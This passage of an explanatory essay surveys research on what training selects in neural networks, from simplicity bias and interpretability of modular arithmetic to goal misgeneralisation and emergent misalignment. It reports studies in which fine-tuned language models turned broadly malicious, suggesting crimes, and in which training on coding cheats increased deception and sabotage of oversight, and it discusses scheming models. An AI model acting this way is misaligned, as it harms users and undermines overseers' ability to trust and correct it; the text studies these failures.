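Mingard and colleagues used an approximation called a Gaussian process, because it is infeasible to keep drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images. Each output of a very wide random network is a sum of contributions from many neurons, so it follows a bell curve. The outputs for different images are correlated, and known formulas give the correlations for an infinitely wide network. With these formulas, one can condition on the labels of the training images and draw answers for the test images from the resulting distribution.

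The two methods agreed closely. Trained networks got 1.88% of the test answers wrong on average, and the random sample got 1.61% wrong. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. Each one's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random sample. By comparison, only about one in 10²⁵ of all possible functions makes three or fewer errors on the test images.

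The agreement held for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD, though it was sometimes less close. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main source of the inductive bias, and that SGD only adjusts it.

This also bears on the disagreement between Hubinger and Carlsmith about how much a bit of length changes a program's probability. In this experiment, training roughly preserved large differences in parameter-space share instead of reducing them to a mild preference, which favours Hubinger's way of reasoning. However, a million runs can't detect functions much rarer than one in a million, so the experiment can't test most of the range. It would also count a schemer and an aligned model as the same function if they gave the same 100 answers.

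### Where the agreement weakens

Mingard and colleagues also gave 20% of the training images random labels. Trained networks then misclassified 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.8% for the random sample. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random sample but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three quarters of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared in the random sample. They suggest that noisy labels weaken the bias. When some functions take up far more of parameter space than others, almost any search will end up at one of them, but the details of the search matter more when the shares are more even.

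This seems to me the most important result in the paper for the argument about AI. The ratings that developers use in post-training contain many mistakes and disagreements, so clean images of digits may be an unusually favourable case. And if aligned and scheming systems took up similar shares of parameter space, those shares would not determine which kind training produces, but the quirks of gradient descent might.

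Those quirks had visible effects even with clean labels. With one variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, which is fair if the question is why networks generalise at all. But a factor of two in the error rate would matter to someone worried about rare but serious misbehaviour.

The Gaussian process is a further limitation because it is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues cite another group that found larger differences between trained and random networks when it sampled finite-width networks with a different approximate method. In the Gaussian process approximation, an infinitely wide network also doesn't develop new internal features as it learns, and those features are where one would expect anything like an aim to appear.

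Simplicity bias isn't guaranteed either. In deep networks whose neurons use certain S-shaped functions, the bias fades as layers are added if the random weights are spread too widely. Engineers don't normally use such settings, but the fading confirms that the Levin bound doesn't produce the bias by itself. The bias also doesn't help with every task. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their seven-input network generalised badly when the target function was complex.

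### Training by guessing

With very few training examples, random guessing can find networks that fit them all, so the approximation is unnecessary. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew all of a network's weights at random until it classified every training example correctly. They report that such networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD.

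Chiang and colleagues mostly used LeNet, a small image network with a little over 10,000 weights, according to the slides for their talk on the paper. It had to tell two kinds of image apart after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. The number of examples has to be small because a random yes/no rule fits 16 labels about once in 65,000 tries and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. LeNet is easily large enough to overfit on this task. According to the slides, it can classify every training example correctly and still get all 10,000 test examples wrong.

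Once a network of this kind classifies its training data correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number brings the measured error, or loss, as close to zero as one likes without changing its answers. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled all the networks to a common size, recalculated the loss, and compared guessed networks only with trained ones that had a similar loss. According to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" without this step, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses. So the comparison shows that networks with similar losses perform similarly however they were found. If SGD helps mainly by reaching low losses that guessing rarely reaches, matching networks by loss hides that benefit.

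Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. This makes the network's outputs so large that the loss and its gradient are nearly zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. SGD then stops with the boundary between the two classes very close to some of those images.

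Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks with each method:

| How the network was found | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The choice of starting weights barely affects guessing, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which class a network predicts. With standard starting weights, SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as guessing. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images, and it improved nearly all of them. The best networks therefore occupy only a small part of the region that fits the data, and SGD moves towards that part.

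Making the network wider improved the results of SGD but not those of guessing, so that improvement comes from SGD. Adding layers made guessing worse and usually either hurt SGD or made no difference, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture rather than from SGD. Deep networks do very well with enough data, so Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

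The architecture's bias raises accuracy from the 50% expected by chance to about 83%, and SGD accounts for most of the remaining improvement. This rules out the claim that SGD contributes almost nothing, at least with 16 images.

It doesn't contradict Mingard and colleagues, who used 10,000 images and found that training and random sampling agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000. SGD may have less influence on the result when there is more data. But their comparison depends on the infinite-width approximation, which Peleg and Hein reject for practical networks, and nobody can check it by guessing with that many images. Chiang and colleagues tried larger training sets with searches that don't use gradients, and the results were again similar to those of SGD. However, these searches improve a network step by step, so they don't test random sampling, as the slides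 acknowledge. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) still describes the question as open for wide and deep networks, and studies it in matrix factorisation, a simplified setting that mathematicians can analyse.

### Why random networks can generalise

Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that random networks generalise under certain conditions. They consider a large network with *W* neurons in each of *D* layers and weights within fixed limits, and draw the weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit *n* training examples. They assume that a much smaller network, with *w* neurons in each of *d* layers, could also explain the data.

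The large network can contain a copy of the small one. Suppose the large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and the small one has 10. A typical layer of the large network then has a million weights. To run the copy, the 10 working neurons in each layer need the right connections to the 10 in the layer before, and their connections to the other 990 must be close to zero. That constrains 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 weights. The other 990,000 can take any allowed value, because they only affect neurons outside the copy.

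In outline, the proof then compares two probabilities:

1. Suppose each constrained weight has to land in a window that covers 1/*q* of its allowed range. There are about *wWD* such weights, so a random network contains a working copy with a probability of at least about *q*^(−*wWD*).
2. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits *n* random examples with a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ε*n*).
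3. Once ε*n* is well above *wWD* ln *q*, the copies take up far more of parameter space than all the networks that fit the data but have an error above ε.

The error of a random network that fits is therefore likely to be at most about *wWD* ln *q* / *n*. If the large network has ten layers, the number of examples it needs depends on the 100,000 constrained weights, not on all ten million. However, ln *q* can grow with the depth of the small network, because small inaccuracies build up from layer to layer.

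This explains how random draws can favour good networks even though bad functions are far more numerous. Hubinger's count of programs relied on the same idea. Madhow and Wang extend the result to wrong labels, but the guarantee soon weakens. If a constant fraction of labels is wrong, the limit on the error is roughly that fraction times *W*, up to logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, this limit is useful only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

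The theorem applies equally to friendly and unfriendly systems. If a small scheming network fit the data, its copies would take up a lot of parameter space for the same reason. The risk of scheming depends on whether the smallest scheming network is larger than the smallest honest one, and nobody has measured the size of either.

### Random changes to language models

In practice, a random draw will never hit a working language model, but one can start from a trained model and measure how much of the surrounding space of weights behaves in nearly the same way. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) calls this the local volume and treats it as the probability that random starting weights would land in that neighbourhood. One of its examples is Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, where the neighbourhood consists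 of models whose predictions are almost identical to the original's. The method measures only the region around one trained model, so it misses any distant weight settings that compute the same function.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, ask what else lies near a language model's weights. They add a small random number to every weight and test the changed model on tasks such as school mathematics and programming. Their main measure is the solution density, the probability that a random change ε improves a model with weights θ and score *s* by at least a margin *m*:

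δ(*m*) = P[*s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*]

In the Qwen2.5 family, this probability rose steadily as the models grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. For some tasks, most random changes to a large model improved its score. The Qwen2.5 models had already had some post-training, but the method also improved a version of the OLMo3 model that had only been pretrained.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They make several thousand randomly changed copies of a model, keep the 50 that score best on some training problems, and answer each new problem by a vote among those 50. With the same amount of computation for training, this mostly matched or beat standard post-training methods on models of up to 8 billion weights. In one test, the method used 2,000 changed copies of a 7-billion-weight model and reached 70% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, in 3.2 minutes on 200 chips. Voting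 accounts for a good part of the success. A single changed copy did substantially worse, and voting also improved the results of the standard methods, to about 79% on Countdown.

Part of the gain is also superficial. The method raised a 3-billion-weight model's score on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems to 86.7%. Of that score, 19 percentage points came from problems the original model had solved but written up in a format the marking program rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

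Without pretraining, the method achieved almost nothing at any size. A much smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests why. They trained simple networks to continue curves, then changed the weights at random and looked at how the networks continued a straight line. The changes hardly affected the behaviour of an untrained network. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so the changes couldn't help. When a network had learned many kinds of curve, the changed versions continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct.

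If large language models work similarly, post-training starts in a small region of program space rather than selecting from the whole space. Pretraining would already have filled that region with variations on what the model learned from human text. Counting all possible programs, or even all possible weight settings, would therefore be a misleading way to estimate what post-training will find.

Choosing a model from that region still carries risk, because selecting it for its score on one task can also change behaviour on tasks that nobody tested. Gan and Isola found that the changed models were specialists, and those that improved most on one task often got worse at others. The larger the model, the less correlated its neighbours' scores on different tasks were. Gan and Isola suggest that a model's neighbours may also differ in personality, but they tested only how well the models performed.

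## What has been found inside trained networks

Random draws show how much of parameter space each function takes up, but not how a network computes its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out from the weights. One of their most complete results concerns a small network that adds two numbers.

### Memorising first, generalising later

Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer trained on this task. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The network made 40,000 passes through about 3,800 pairs of numbers, 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs.

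The network quickly got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, so at that stage it had only memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps, known as grokking, in 2022.

Accuracy on the training pairs was already perfect, so it can't explain the jump. But the training also included weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without a penalty of this kind, though they cite other researchers who think it can happen without one.

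### Adding on a circle

The network's method is easier to follow on a clock with seven hours, where 5 + 4 gives 2.

1. Place each number on a circle, a seventh of a turn (about 51.4°) per unit. The number 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Record each position as a cosine and a sine: (−0.223, −0.975) for 5 and (−0.901, −0.434) for 4.
2. Combine the two positions with the school formulas for adding angles. The new cosine is cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223. The new sine is sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the coordinates of 102.9°, where the number 2 sits.
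3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the one just computed. The right answer scores 1.
4. Repeat this on a circle where each unit is two sevenths of a turn, and add up the scores.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First circle | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Second circle | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
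| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second circle increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, the lead on a single circle would be only about 0.0015. The network used five circles, on which adding 1 to a number moved it 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

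Nanda and colleagues tested this reading in several ways. Of 56 possible circles, or frequencies, only six appeared with any strength in the weights that first represent the numbers, and later parts of the network used five of those. The formula for the cosine contains its two products in equal amounts, and at one frequency the network had 44.6 of one and 43.6 of the other. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the others slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula, adjusting only the strength of each of the five waves, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value.

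This network contains a program in a useful sense, because someone can write the program down, run it by hand, and predict the effect of damaging a given part.

The program also formed gradually. Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss at earlier stages of training, first with only those frequencies left in, then with only those removed. Both measures changed steadily before the jump. The network first memorised the answers, then built up the circles alongside them. The jump came in the last phase, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that weight decay disfavours the memorised solution because it is more complex, and that until this solution is gone, it adds noise that spoils the general algorithm's answers.

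Two solutions both got every training pair right, so something other than accuracy determined which one training produced. Here it was a penalty on the size of the weights, which the engineers controlled. It is less comforting that the new program was forming well before it showed up in tests on unseen pairs. The measures that did detect it depended on having already decoded the finished network.

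### Other networks, other algorithms

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza, which some networks use instead. On the seven-hour clock, the pairs that add up to 2 are 0 and 2, 1 and 1, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and that line identifies the sum. When the two points in a pair are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the line is hard to identify, so the network needs other circles as well.

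Networks switched sharply between the two methods as the researchers changed the networks' width and the strength of their attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), treats both as versions of a single, more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a whole number below 35 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 5 and by 7. If the remainders are 3 and 2, for example, the number is 23. Each circle similarly narrows down the answer, and several together identify it. Whether these networks learned the same program therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

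Networks trained on modular multiplication were harder to interpret than those trained on addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a multiplication network used all frequencies equally, without the few circles that had made addition interpretable. The paper did not fully explain the network's algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributed the apparent disorder to how researchers had analyzed the network.

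On the seven-hour clock, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. (Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.) Numbers can therefore be multiplied by adding their exponents. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few clear frequencies appeared, and the network turned out to be adding on circles again.

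### Furman's hypothesis

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Zach Furman generalises from such cases. He proposes that deep learning succeeds because it is a practical way to search for simple programs that explain the data. On this view, it approximates prediction with the universal prior without going through every program.

Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly use Solomonoff's method to help explain deep learning, and Furman says the idea didn't originate with him. An earlier discussion, *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, reached a similar conclusion with what it called "a lot of hand waving".

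Furman defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs. Without that limit, a single lookup table for the whole task would count as a program. Any network's wiring combines simple operations, whatever its weights, so the claim is about the additional structure that training creates. Furman compares a network to a chip with a generic grid of logic blocks, which an engineer can configure into many different circuits.

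His evidence beyond modular addition starts with InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues analyzed in 2020. One of its neurons responds to dogs' heads, and its strongest inputs come from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Another detects cars by combining inputs from neurons that detect wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors for many categories, much as a programmer reuses a subroutine.

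Furman also offers indirect evidence. Approximating an arbitrary function of a million pixels would take an impossibly large network, so networks of practical size can succeed only because real tasks have structure they can exploit. He thinks they exploit the way these tasks break down into simpler steps. Random labels have no short explanation, which would account for networks memorising them but generalising from real ones. These facts fit his hypothesis, but also the simpler claim that networks favour simple functions, however they compute them.

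One of two gaps Furman admits is that he can't yet say what a program is in a continuous space of weights. If the weights change gradually from a setting that clearly runs program A to one that clearly runs program B, the network's behaviour changes smoothly, so there is no obvious point at which A becomes B. He suspects that the answer lies in degeneracies, which are directions in which the weights can change without affecting what the network does. For example, a neuron that never fires has no effect on the output, so two networks with the same number of weights can differ in effective size.

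The other gap is how gradient descent finds such programs. It would have to favour short ones, although the error measure does not depend on length. It would also have to do this quickly, while the known ways of approximating the universal prior take exponential time.

One commenter on the post objected that all networks with the same architecture are equally long when viewed as programs, so the claim must be about simple functions. Furman replied that the weights determine an "effective program", which in turn determines the function. Two weight settings can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training, because gradient descent depends only on the current implementation and its surroundings.

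That is a good reason to care about implementations. But "effective program" still has no exact definition, so the hypothesis is hard to test on a network that nobody has decoded. The same commenter pointed out that architecture and training on altered copies of the data also affect generalisation, which a universal preference for simplicity doesn't explain on its own.

Another commenter, who has a doctorate from a program synthesis lab, at first saw little in the post beyond the familiar point that programs are a fancy way to fit curves. Furman answered that he was claiming the reverse, that what looks like generic curve-fitting is a search for programs built from reusable parts. The commenter then wondered who still disagreed with that, but expected networks to resemble evolved organisms, modular in many ways but also full of "crazy coupling and fragility". This seems a more likely description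 of a large network than either a tidy program or an unstructured set of numbers.

### Construction by small steps

Furman chose the word "synthesis" partly because he expects that training constructs programs more than it enumerates them. He considers this the sharpest difference from Solomonoff's method. The best evidence for it comes from programs that gradient descent fails to find.

Suppose a network must learn to tell whether an odd number of ten particular switches, out of fifty, are on. A modest network can compute this, but there are about ten billion ways to choose ten switches from fifty, and a guess based on only nine of the right ones is no better than chance. Gradient descent therefore provides almost no indication of how to adjust the network's weights.

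One commenter recalled an experiment that combined several simple judgements about images in this way. Training stopped working at around four judgements, but worked with up to twenty when the network also received feedback on each judgement separately.

Furman's own example is a pseudorandom function, a short program whose output looks random to anyone without its key. A large enough network can contain one, and an ideal learner that considered every setting of the weights would find it from fairly little data. Gradient descent can't be expected to find it, because a fast general method for finding such functions would break modern cryptography. The hypothesis that training amounts to a random draw from the weight settings that fit the data held up well on handwritten digits, but it must therefore fail for some tasks.

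This kind of construction is still selection, because the process keeps small changes that improve the score. But it can then reach a program only through a series of improvements, which counting finished programs or weighting them by length doesn't take into account. A program that helps only once all its parts are in place is hard to reach, even if the space contains many copies of it.

Hubinger's route to scheming has this weakness if a model gains nothing from having only some of the parts scheming requires. But pretraining on human text may already have supplied those parts, such as an understanding of deception and of how training works, for reasons unrelated to scheming.

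### Wolfram's minimal models

Wolfram also ran training experiments and came to nearly the opposite view about what training produces. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he replaced the neural network with what he calls a rule array, a grid in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. The choice of rule in each cell serves as a weight. To train the array, he switched the rule in one random cell, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated this many times.

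This was enough for a surprising range of tasks. One array produced a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps and then died out. Another learned to approximate a function with several jumps after 50,000 mutations. Arrays built from the logical operations AND and XOR learned various yes/no functions of three inputs. Wolfram also trained a stripped-down transformer by random mutation, and it learned to continue a sine wave.

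The arrays worked, but Wolfram usually couldn't see how. Different runs reached the same goal in different ways, and few of the results looked like something an engineer would build. He concludes that training finds a computation that "just happens to achieve the right results", and compares this to building a wall from stones found lying around instead of from bricks made to fit. He thinks computational irreducibility supplies the computations that training draws on and also rules out a general human-level explanation of what a trained system does, although there will always be pockets of regularity.

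His best evidence is a comparison between arrays that compute the table for rule 30. The one he built by hand from a logical formula was easy to follow, but it was considerably larger than the smallest possible arrays. It was also larger than the arrays he found by mutation, which were unreadable. This result counts against the expectation that a preference for short programs will produce readable ones.

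Other results in the same work support a less sweeping conclusion, because whether the solution was readable depended on the search as well as the task. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the most helpful single change, he got what he calls a very "mechanical" solution to the task of surviving for a set number of steps. The same method got stuck on the function with jumps. His random mutations also had no equivalent of the weight decay that cleared memorised answers out of the addition network, so useless clutter could remain.

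Wolfram judged the arrays mostly by looking at pictures of them, and he expects their behaviour to be irreducible but hasn't proved it. He could be wrong, since the multiplication network also looked disordered until someone rearranged the numbers.

His description of training as sampling also fits his own procedure poorly. In one run he tried 1,705 mutations, and 780 of them, each of which passed a test, contributed to the final array. An array made this way is closer to something built than something found. Furman and Wolfram could agree on this and still disagree about whether people can hope to understand the result.

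### Convergence, and how much remains unexplained

Furman lists evidence that separately trained networks have a good deal in common inside, which would be surprising if training picked up whatever computation happened to work. Researchers can often translate the internal activity of one image network into that of another with a simple linear formula, even when the architectures differ. Early layers of image networks develop detectors much like those in the visual cortex of primates. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) adds a case from a very different kind of network, an image generator trained to add numbers presented as pictures, which also grokked and used the same trigonometric identities.

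Some of Furman's evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites CLIP, which represents a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" in nearly the same way. But CLIP was trained to do this, so the match doesn't show that networks converge without being trained to.

The evidence still counts against the idea that training produces arbitrary internal structure each time. But similar representations don't imply similar programs. Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles but then do different calculations with them. Hubinger's aligned models and schemers likewise share a model of the world but use it for different aims. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence about whether aims converge.

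All this detailed evidence comes from a very small part of deep learning. The addition network has just over 220,000 weights, and a model with a trillion weights is more than four million times as large. Furman himself wrote in 2026 that clean, complete explanations are very rare, and that work on real language models typically explains only a small portion of the network. There are partial successes, such as induction heads, which are components that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time.

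Furman argues that the lack of explanations isn't evidence that there are no programs to find. He cites a 2017 study that applied neuroscience methods, such as disabling single transistors, to a chip that ran Atari games. The methods revealed little about how the chip worked, although it was certainly running programs.

The comparison shows that the failure may lie with the tools. It doesn't show that a language model resembles the chip, because engineers designed the chip to run programs and nobody designed what training puts into the weights. The unexplained part of a large model is compatible with both Furman's view and Wolfram's. The networks that researchers have explained most completely do fixed calculations, such as adding two numbers, so they give little idea of what an aim would look like in the weights.

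## What training selects in language models: experiments and incidents

Researchers can't yet determine a large network's aims by inspecting its weights, so they have to infer them from its behaviour. Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a system's aims, because systems with different aims can earn the same score there. Researchers learn more from situations where two aims that required the same actions in training require different ones. Experimenters have created such situations in video games and in language models, and in July 2026 one arose unplanned on a large scale.

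### The player that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment in which a network learned to go right instead of fetching a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes to earn more. The network's only reward was ten points for reaching the coin. A computer generated the levels, so the network couldn't memorise them and had to learn to get past enemies and obstacles in general. When the researchers moved the coin, the network kept these skills but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the skills carry over to the new situation without the intended aim.

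Such failures are easy to miss because a player that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained player got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained player kept running right when it had missed the coin, so the difference may only reflect that it was better at staying alive.

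To say that a player has the wrong aim, one also has to show that it has an aim at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ through the game. An "agent" heads for some goal *R*, while a "device" *d* follows a fixed rule without a goal. Each explanation averages over the goals or devices that it allows:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_device(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

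Here η is the probability assigned to each goal or device before anyone sees the path. A player's goal has misgeneralised if the player earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on a small grid. One player kept walking to the square where the goal used to be, and its path was about eight million times more probable for an agent than for a device. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and the calculation gave only a 7% probability that it was an agent. The method gives a numerical version of the standard suggested earlier for Wolfram's programs, which was whether ascribing a purpose makes behaviour simpler to explain. Langosco and colleagues concede that nobody can do the calculation for a large and complex environment.

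Even in this simple game, the aim was hard to identify, because "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the same behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the player ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses the moves, gave its highest estimates when the player was touching the wall. The two parts had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network has a single slot for its goal.

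In other games, the reward also fit more than one goal. In one maze, a player learned to reach a yellow line. When researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so something else in the training must have. In another game, the player earned points only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and the player learned to pursue them for their own sake. When they became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half of them.

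More varied training helped, but the amount of variety needed depended on the game. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication that kept every training coin within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the player still learned to find coins anywhere. The maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues had trained a player to find cheese in the top right corner, and they had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the player stopped using the corner as a guide.

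### Emergent misalignment

These players began with random weights, whereas a language model first learns about many kinds of goals in pretraining, and further training can draw on them.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of data, using 6,000 requests for code with answers that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

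Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and compared different kinds of training data. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, then gave them 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

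| Further training | Effect on the test prompts |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | No broad misalignment |
| Wrong answers in any of the eight fields | Broad misalignment, slightly more when the errors were subtle |
| Wrong answers, given to a model without safety training | About as much misalignment |
| Rewards for wrong answers, with no examples to copy | Broad misalignment |
| Cheating on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
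| Insecure code, then 200 harmless examples | Misalignment gone |

Thousands of written answers might carry traces of a bad character for the model to copy, but in the experiment with rewards, each reward was a single number, which carries very little information. Wang and colleagues infer from this that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already had some representation of it. The experiment without safety training rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that training on wrong answers merely undoes safety training and reveals how the model would behave without it. Before the fine-tuning, that model gave misaligned answers to 7% of the prompts, in a few narrow areas, and it became broadly misaligned only afterward.

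Most of these tests measure what a model writes in reply to provocative questions, which is very different from pursuing an aim over weeks. The rates also depend on the grader, so percentages from different papers are not comparable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 56 questions and counts an answer as misaligned if GPT-4o scores its alignment below 30, while Wang and colleagues made their grader stricter than the original one.

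The effect is also fragile. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports fine-tuning two smaller models on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary conversations making up half the training data. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant emergent misalignment, in 18% of its answers (±8 percentage points). Developers' post-training data is far more varied, so a few bad examples in it need not have the same effect as a data set that contains nothing else.

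### Why the model doesn't just learn to give bad car advice

The copies of GPT-4o could have fit the training data by becoming bad only at car advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow solution with the general one and found the general one much easier to achieve, by measures of efficiency and stability.

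Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution by a different method. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of gradient descent steps at each stage. A schedule that alternates between small and large steps might move the model out of one solution and into another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the bad advice better than the other but also behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest such difference shrank as they collected more answers, as it would if it came from chance. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the model fitted the bad advice more closely. They tested only one model and one kind of advice, so narrower solutions may exist that no change of schedule will reach.

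This result illustrates, in a language model, the third premise of the argument from program space. Two solutions fit the data, and something other than the score favoured the worse one. This may be simplicity bias, since "give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice about cars and good advice about everything else". But the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in, and here pretraining has largely determined that language. A model that already has a concept of a villain needs only a small change to become one. A randomly initialised network has no such concept, so counts over random networks can't reveal this bias.

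Wang and colleagues found something like that concept inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 that had become more active in the misaligned copies and tested them by adding them to the original model's activity. Ten had a strong effect. The most effective, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned when they added it and suppressed the fine-tuned copies' misbehaviour when they subtracted it. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

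This evidence is causal, because changing the feature changed the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the feature explains everything. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that later training creates. If so, researchers would keep finding features from pretraining while missing the newer ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, once with the most upvoted answers and once with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. Good answers should not suggest a bad character, so part of the effect may be forgetting, in which training on any unfamiliar material overwrites some of what the model learned in post-training. The correct answers that Wang and colleagues used came from GPT-4o itself, which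 may be why they caused no such forgetting. On human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic use emergent misalignment as evidence for their persona selection model, the view that post-training mostly refines one of the characters learned in pretraining. They call this character the assistant. They ask what sort of character would give the answer in a training example, and they expect training on it to make the assistant more like that character.

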